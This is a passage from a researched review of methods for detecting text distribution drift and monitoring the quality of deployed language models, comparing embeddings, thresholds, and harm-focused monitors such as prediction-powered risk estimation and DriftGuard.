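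Sodar and Sekseria (2023), in *Detecting Covariate Drift in Text Data Using Document Embeddings and Dimensionality Reduction*, did include unchanged batches. Their reference was 15,000 articles with no sports news from AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. They then drew batches of 5,000 articles with between 0% and 100% sports, five batches for each level, and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and MMD, counting a p-value below 0.05 as drift. The table gives the average p-values for the two lowest levels. Doc2Vec extends Word2Vec to whole documents, while LSA and PCA reduce the number of dimensions in a vector.

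| Representation | 0% sports, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0% sports, MMD | 10% sports, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 10% sports, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with LSA | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec with PCA | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BERT with PCA | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BERT was the best of the three representations because it responded to the sports news and not to the unchanged batches. TF-IDF with MMD flagged drift even when there was none, so its alarms don't indicate whether the text has changed. A ranking by sensitivity alone would have missed this difference, because TF-IDF did as well as BERT on the batches with 10% sports.

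The false alarms may come from how the authors built the vectors. They fitted TF-IDF and Doc2Vec on the reference articles, so both could represent those articles slightly better than new ones, and a sensitive test could detect the difference. BERT learned from other texts beforehand, so it would represent both sets equally well. If this is right, anyone who uses TF-IDF should fit it on texts outside both the baseline and the production data. The study used only one dataset and five batches per level, so it cannot give precise false-alarm rates.

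The Sentiment140 study mentioned earlier, *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, has the same gap. It compares 1.6 million tweets that originally contained emoticons with 359 tweets about chosen subjects. The study reduced each model's embeddings to two dimensions and compared the plots by eye. RoBERTa-base and Falcon 1B separated the two sources with some overlap, while GPT-2, Falcon 7B and Llama-2 7B separated them clearly. Model size does not fully explain the difference, because the standard GPT-2 is about a tenth the size of Falcon 1B. The paper describes its method as "ad hoc" and qualitative. It does not plot two samples from the same source, which would have shown how much separation to expect without a shift.

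### What newer comparisons add

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare embeddings or use more recent ones, but none repeats the Fiddler experiment with current models. *Neural Total Variation Distance Estimators for Changepoint Detection in News Data* (2025) tries to find the dates when the content of the news changed. TF-IDF was consistently less accurate than embeddings from DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, and slower because its vectors were longer.

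*Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2025), a small workshop study, found the opposite order in posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 US election. Comparing average TF-IDF vectors before and after an event detected 75% of the shifts, while comparing average MiniLM vectors detected 25%. The JSD between cluster shares, which is Fiddler's measure, also detected 75%. These rates are all multiples of 25%, so they may rest on as few as four cases, and the study reports no false-alarm rates for them. The weak MiniLM result may well reflect the averaging more than the embedding, since averaging can hide a large change in the mix of topics.

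A clustered measure, MAUVE, also did well on the real chatbot prompts that Seegmiller and Preum studied. It divides the embedding space into cells before comparing two sets of prompts, and it distinguished real shifts from random splits better than the other measures did. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, showed a smaller difference, falling from 0.57 for random splits to 0.49 between user groups. Perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts the prompts, stayed closer to its random-split value. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the model's vast pre-training makes even unfamiliar prompts easy to predict.

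The alarm needs calibrating even with better embeddings. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) used the multilingual-e5-large encoder to compare scientific abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4. The embeddings separated the two well, but the theoretical threshold for their new test did not reliably give the intended false-alarm rate. Setting the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the labels of the two samples brought the rate close to the intended one.

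The choice of baseline can matter as much as the embedding. In *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2025) looked for the message at which a professional conversation turns to requests for personal information. They represented messages with either TF-IDF or OpenAI's newer text-embedding-3-large. Their detector located the turn well when it compared each message with normal messages from many other conversations, but when it used earlier messages from the same conversation, it did no better than always picking the fourth message.

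### Choosing for a particular system

Published rankings are a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, which should include at least one inexpensive sentence encoder and TF-IDF. The final choice requires a test on the system's own texts:

1. Decide which change the monitor must detect, such as fraud complaints rising from 2% to 10% of a bank's messages.
2. Reserve part of the baseline data, and cluster the rest with each embedding and several numbers of clusters, for example 5, 10 and 20.
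3. For each combination, set the threshold on unchanged batches so that all have the same false-alarm rate.
4. Add fraud complaints to other reserved batches, at several levels up to 10%.
5. Count how many of these batches exceed the threshold, and choose the cheapest combination that detects enough of them.

The test should include harmless past changes, such as a seasonal rise in questions about holiday spending. If an embedding triggers alarms for these as often as for the fraud complaints, its extra sensitivity is of little use.

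Anyone who depends on a hosted embedding model also needs to plan for its withdrawal. OpenAI scheduled its first-generation embedding models, including Ada-001, to shut down on 4 January 2024, a month after the Fiddler paper appeared. OpenAI still offers Ada-002 for $0.10 per million tokens, though its *text-embedding-ada-002* page labels it an "older embedding model" and rates its performance as low. A 2026 *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum lists models due to shut down that year, with a correction that the newer text-embedding-3-small is not among them.

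When an embedding model is no longer available, the stored centroids become useless. The operator then has to embed the baseline texts again with another model, recluster them and set a new threshold, which is possible only if someone has kept the original texts.

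## What an alarm says about a deployed language model

The paper's one account of a real alarm comes from a popular online design platform, which used Fiddler's system to monitor its users' search queries. A neural network trained on the platform's own data turned each query into a vector of 384 numbers, so none of the six embeddings from the comparison were used. Gupta and colleagues clustered 500,000 baseline queries and compared them with 1.3 million production queries from the next two and a half months, calculating one drift value per day.

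The drift value rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster of queries that were gibberish or not in English. An investigation found that the data pipeline had begun to process such queries differently that week. The monitor had detected a real change, and the clusters made it easy to trace, but people may well have been typing the same things as before. Gupta and colleagues do not report whether the search results got worse, or how many other alarms the system raised in those months.

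### Tracing an alarm to its cause

During the 18 months of deployment, Fiddler's customers wanted to know what each cluster contained as well as how far the drift value had moved. Fiddler added three tools for this purpose:

- Representative examples let a person read a few typical texts from each cluster.
- Distinctive terms summarise a cluster in a few words. The system finds them with TF-IDF. A cluster of bank messages might get "refund", "charge" and "dispute". Gupta and colleagues chose this method because it is quick and cheap.
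- UMAP maps show baseline and production texts as points on a flat picture. UMAP is an algorithm that reduces long vectors to two numbers while keeping neighbouring points together as far as possible.

A map can show where new texts have gathered, but it doesn't give a drift value, and reducing 1,536 dimensions to two distorts some distances. In the paper's example, a few posts from every category fall outside that category's main group. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is an effect of the projection, or that the Ada-002 embeddings reflect real subgroups within the topics.

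That example is a case study with a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into five categories, using Ada-002 embeddings. Gupta and colleagues took a random sample of 2,500 posts as the baseline, then simulated production data with different mixtures of categories. The drift value was highest when every post was about religion, and on the map those posts were mostly in the same area as the baseline's religion posts.

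The case study gives no accuracy figures for the classifier, though assessing the model's performance is one of its stated purposes. Accuracy could rise or fall when drift is high, because the classifier had already seen religion posts in training. Suppose it labels 95% of religion posts and 85% of the others correctly. Its accuracy is 87% on an even mix of the five categories and 95% on religion posts alone. If it instead labels 75% of religion posts and 90% of the others correctly, its accuracy falls from 87% to 75% with the same drift value. The paper doesn't measure whether drift predicts failure, here or in its other experiments.

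### Does more drift mean worse answers?

Seegmiller and Preum's study of WildChat prompts addresses this question for language models. Their LENS framework has 192 settings, each pairing a set of training prompts with test prompts from a later period, another group of users or another place. They tuned three base models on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models, and compared each with a model tuned on data that matched the test prompts, on 100 prompts per setting.

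The MAUVE scores compare samples of 1,000 prompts, and a lower score means more shift.

| What differs | Settings | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random splits) | 72 | 0.96 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The shift and the losses both grew over time. For example, a model tuned on the first four of twelve periods lost 53% of its comparisons on prompts from the eighth. Across the three kinds of shift, however, a larger shift did not always mean more losses. In the clearest case, models tuned on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California lost 77% of comparisons, while the average for shifts over time was 44%, even though MAUVE was 0.54 for both.

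Part of the difference comes from the experimental design. In the time settings, the competing model trained on all periods up to the test, so much of its data came from the same months as the older model's. In the other settings, it trained only on the test population, so the two models' training data differed much more. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed that heavy users often sent variations of one template. A model tuned on the same group may have seen near-copies of the test prompts, which would help explain why the model it was compared with won only 2% of the time.

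The missing loss rate for random splits is a more serious gap. Two models tuned on different random samples should win about equally often, and checking this would have shown whether the comparison was fair. The results also come from small models and a single judge, and they don't show how much quality is lost at a given drift value.

### When drift and harm come apart

Some drift is harmless. Before a holiday, a bank's customers may ask its chatbot far more questions about spending abroad, and the chatbot may answer all of them correctly. It then needs no repair, although the people who run the monitor may want a baseline that includes last year's holiday season.

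Other drift is harmful. When a strike fills an airline's support queue, a chatbot with no information about the strike may give customers a made-up refund policy. The drift value could be the same as in the holiday example. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check the model's answers to texts from the cluster that grew.

A model can also fail while its inputs stay the same, because the right answer has changed. If the bank raises its overdraft fee, customers can ask about it in the same words as before, but a chatbot with old information will give the wrong answer.

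The model itself may also change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant to three changes the company made in March and April 2026. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep replies short. The company's internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, though a broader set later showed a 3% drop from the brevity instruction. Anthropic's *Model output quality*, a status notice, reports that bugs also degraded some responses from two Claude models in August and September 2025. Neither case came from a change in what users asked, so neither should have triggered an alarm from a monitor that embeds users' messages.

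Long conversations can produce a similar failure. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran 100-turn dialogues in which a model had to track something such as a budget or an inventory. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. When the model received a correct summary of the current state instead of the whole conversation, its accuracy stayed more than 0.5 higher.

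The replies gave little sign of the problem because they stayed fairly consistent and coherent. A model that has lost count can still reason sensibly from the wrong number. Şenol applied five drift detectors to measures of reply quality, and none gave a dependable early warning across models. The measures may be only part of the reason, since a single 100-turn conversation contains so little data that the detectors could find only very large drops.

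### Rare prompts

A drift value is least useful for prompts that are rare but dangerous, as when requests for help with a new kind of malware make up 0.1% of traffic and all fall in a cluster that previously had a 10% share.

1. The cluster's share rises from 10% to 10.09%, because the old prompts now make up only 99.9% of the total.
2. The share of all the other clusters falls from 90% to 89.91%.
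3. For small differences, the JSD is about ⅛ × (0.0009²/0.1 + 0.0009²/0.9), or 0.000001 nats.

The design platform received about 17,000 queries a day. The paper does not specify how many clusters its monitor used, but with 10, the noise formula given earlier implies an average drift value of about 0.00007 nats on a day when nothing has changed, about 60 times the effect of the malware requests. If the threshold were set to give false alarms on 5% of days, the malware requests would raise the chance of an alarm only to about 5.5%.

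Collecting more production data would not solve the problem. Even if the platform pooled all 1.3 million queries, the noise would be nearly three times the signal, mainly because the baseline is itself a sample. Using 100 clusters would not help much either. If the requests all fell in a cluster with a 1% share, the signal and the average noise would both be 11 times larger.

If dangerous prompts made up 0.1% of the platform's traffic, there would be 17 a day, which one person could easily read. The practical way to find them is with a classifier that checks every prompt. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, that person would have about 170 more to read each day. Using a classifier also requires knowing what kind of danger to look for, whereas a drift monitor can respond to changes nobody anticipated, if they are large enough.

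### Testing for harm directly

Several 2026 papers try to estimate harm instead of inferring it from drift. The most direct approach is to obtain correct answers for a small random sample and use a second model to make that sample go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate a model's risk, such as its share of wrong answers, in this way:

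estimated risk = risk according to the second model on unlabelled cases + (true risk − risk according to the second model on labelled cases)

Suppose the second model marks 8% of a chatbot's unlabelled answers as wrong. In the sample that people have checked, it marks 9% as wrong and the people mark 12%. The model's figure is 3 percentage points too low there, so adding 3 points to the 8% gives an estimate of 11%. A poor second model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as people check a random sample of answers and not just the ones customers complained about.

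The monitor raises an alarm when the lower confidence bound on the average risk since deployment exceeds the upper bound on the original risk plus a chosen tolerance. This rule limits the probability of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs. The limit was 25% in most of the experiments, which is loose if an alarm switches off the model but perhaps acceptable if it calls in a person.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions. At each step, the monitor received one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. The questions became harder after step 200, and the true risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the labels. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about step 450.

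The guarantee is valuable, but the model answered about 3,500 more questions during the 220-step delay before the alarm. Averaging over the whole deployment can make the delay longer. If a model works well for 1,000 steps and its risk then jumps by 20 percentage points, the average takes another 333 steps to rise by 5 points, even with no allowance for uncertainty. Restarting the average periodically would shorten the delay but would weaken the overall guarantee against false alarms.

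When current labels are unavailable, testers can also recreate the change on old data whose correct answers are known. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish a change in the population from a fault in the pipeline, since both can produce the same drift. A music service may record less listening because its customers have lost interest, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a faulty database join has replaced their activity with zeros, which does not.

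The method simulates a population change by giving more weight to the old records that resemble current customers. It simulates a pipeline fault by damaging the old records in the same way, for example by deleting the same proportion of ages. Comparing the model's predictions on the altered records with the known answers shows how well it performs. Repairing one fault at a time in the test shows which repair would help most.

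For a model that predicts cancellations, with values missing from some records, the average error in estimating accuracy was:

| What the test reproduces | Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (assumes unchanged performance) | 13.5 |
| Pipeline fault only | 12.3 |
| Population change only | 4.5 |
| Both | 3.0 |

In a simulated twelve-week deployment, a failed join affected many records in the sixth week, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed payment code mattered more, which is evidence against treating the largest drift as the most urgent. The method also missed a sharp deterioration in the eighth week, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. It assumes that customers with the same recorded characteristics behave as they used to, so it cannot detect when the correct prediction for those customers changes.

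Leest and colleagues used tables of customer and other records and introduced the faults themselves. The design platform could have benefited from the same idea by running old queries with known good results through the new pipeline and counting how many searches got worse.

In content moderation, a model can miss more abuse of one kind while the overall text barely changes. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines five monitors, any of which can trigger an update: overall text drift, attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, the amount of toxicity it predicts, and the toxic comments it misses. On later data from Civil Comments, which Fiddler also used, the overall drift score was 0.08, far below the threshold of 0.30. But identity attacks rose by 3.3 percentage points, and missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 points as a share of all comments.

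The lack of an alarm from the overall monitor is weaker evidence than it appears. The monitor compared character sequences instead of embeddings, and Xin and colleagues chose its threshold without calibrating it on unchanged data. When they replaced the comments with DynaHate, a separate collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers, the score was still only 0.28, so the threshold was too high to detect even this drastic change. The two most informative monitors also need labels, which a live service would usually get late, if at all.

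After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the model on 800 recent comments, chosen mainly because the model was likely to get them wrong. The share of toxic comments the model caught rose from 85% to 88% on Civil Comments and from 71% to 85% on DynaHate. Some of the gain may come from the cut-off for calling a comment toxic, which was reset on new data only for the updated models. Overall accuracy on DynaHate reached only 60%.

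DriftGuard also beat a model updated on 800 randomly chosen comments, balanced between toxic and non-toxic. That model caught 82% on DynaHate. This comparison is less secure because the model's published figures imply that 43% of the test comments were toxic, while those for the other two models imply 55%, although all three were supposedly given the same test.

### What to ask for besides a drift chart

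Agreed practice is still lacking. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, record practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods. A reviewer who receives a drift chart as evidence that a language model still works could reasonably ask for:

- the error rate on a random sample of recent answers, with its uncertainty. If people check 200 answers and find 10% wrong, the margin is about 4 percentage points either way;
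- the same error rate for each important user group, language and type of task, since an average can hide a group for which the model works badly;
- results on a fixed set of test questions, repeated after every change to the model, its instructions or its settings, with someone responsible for updating the correct answers;
- a dated list of those changes and of changes to the data pipeline, to compare with the chart;
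- a separate count of rare dangerous prompts, and an estimate of how many the filter misses;
- the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold, measured on days when the model worked well;
- a record of past alarms and what caused them, together with any failures that occurred without an alarm.
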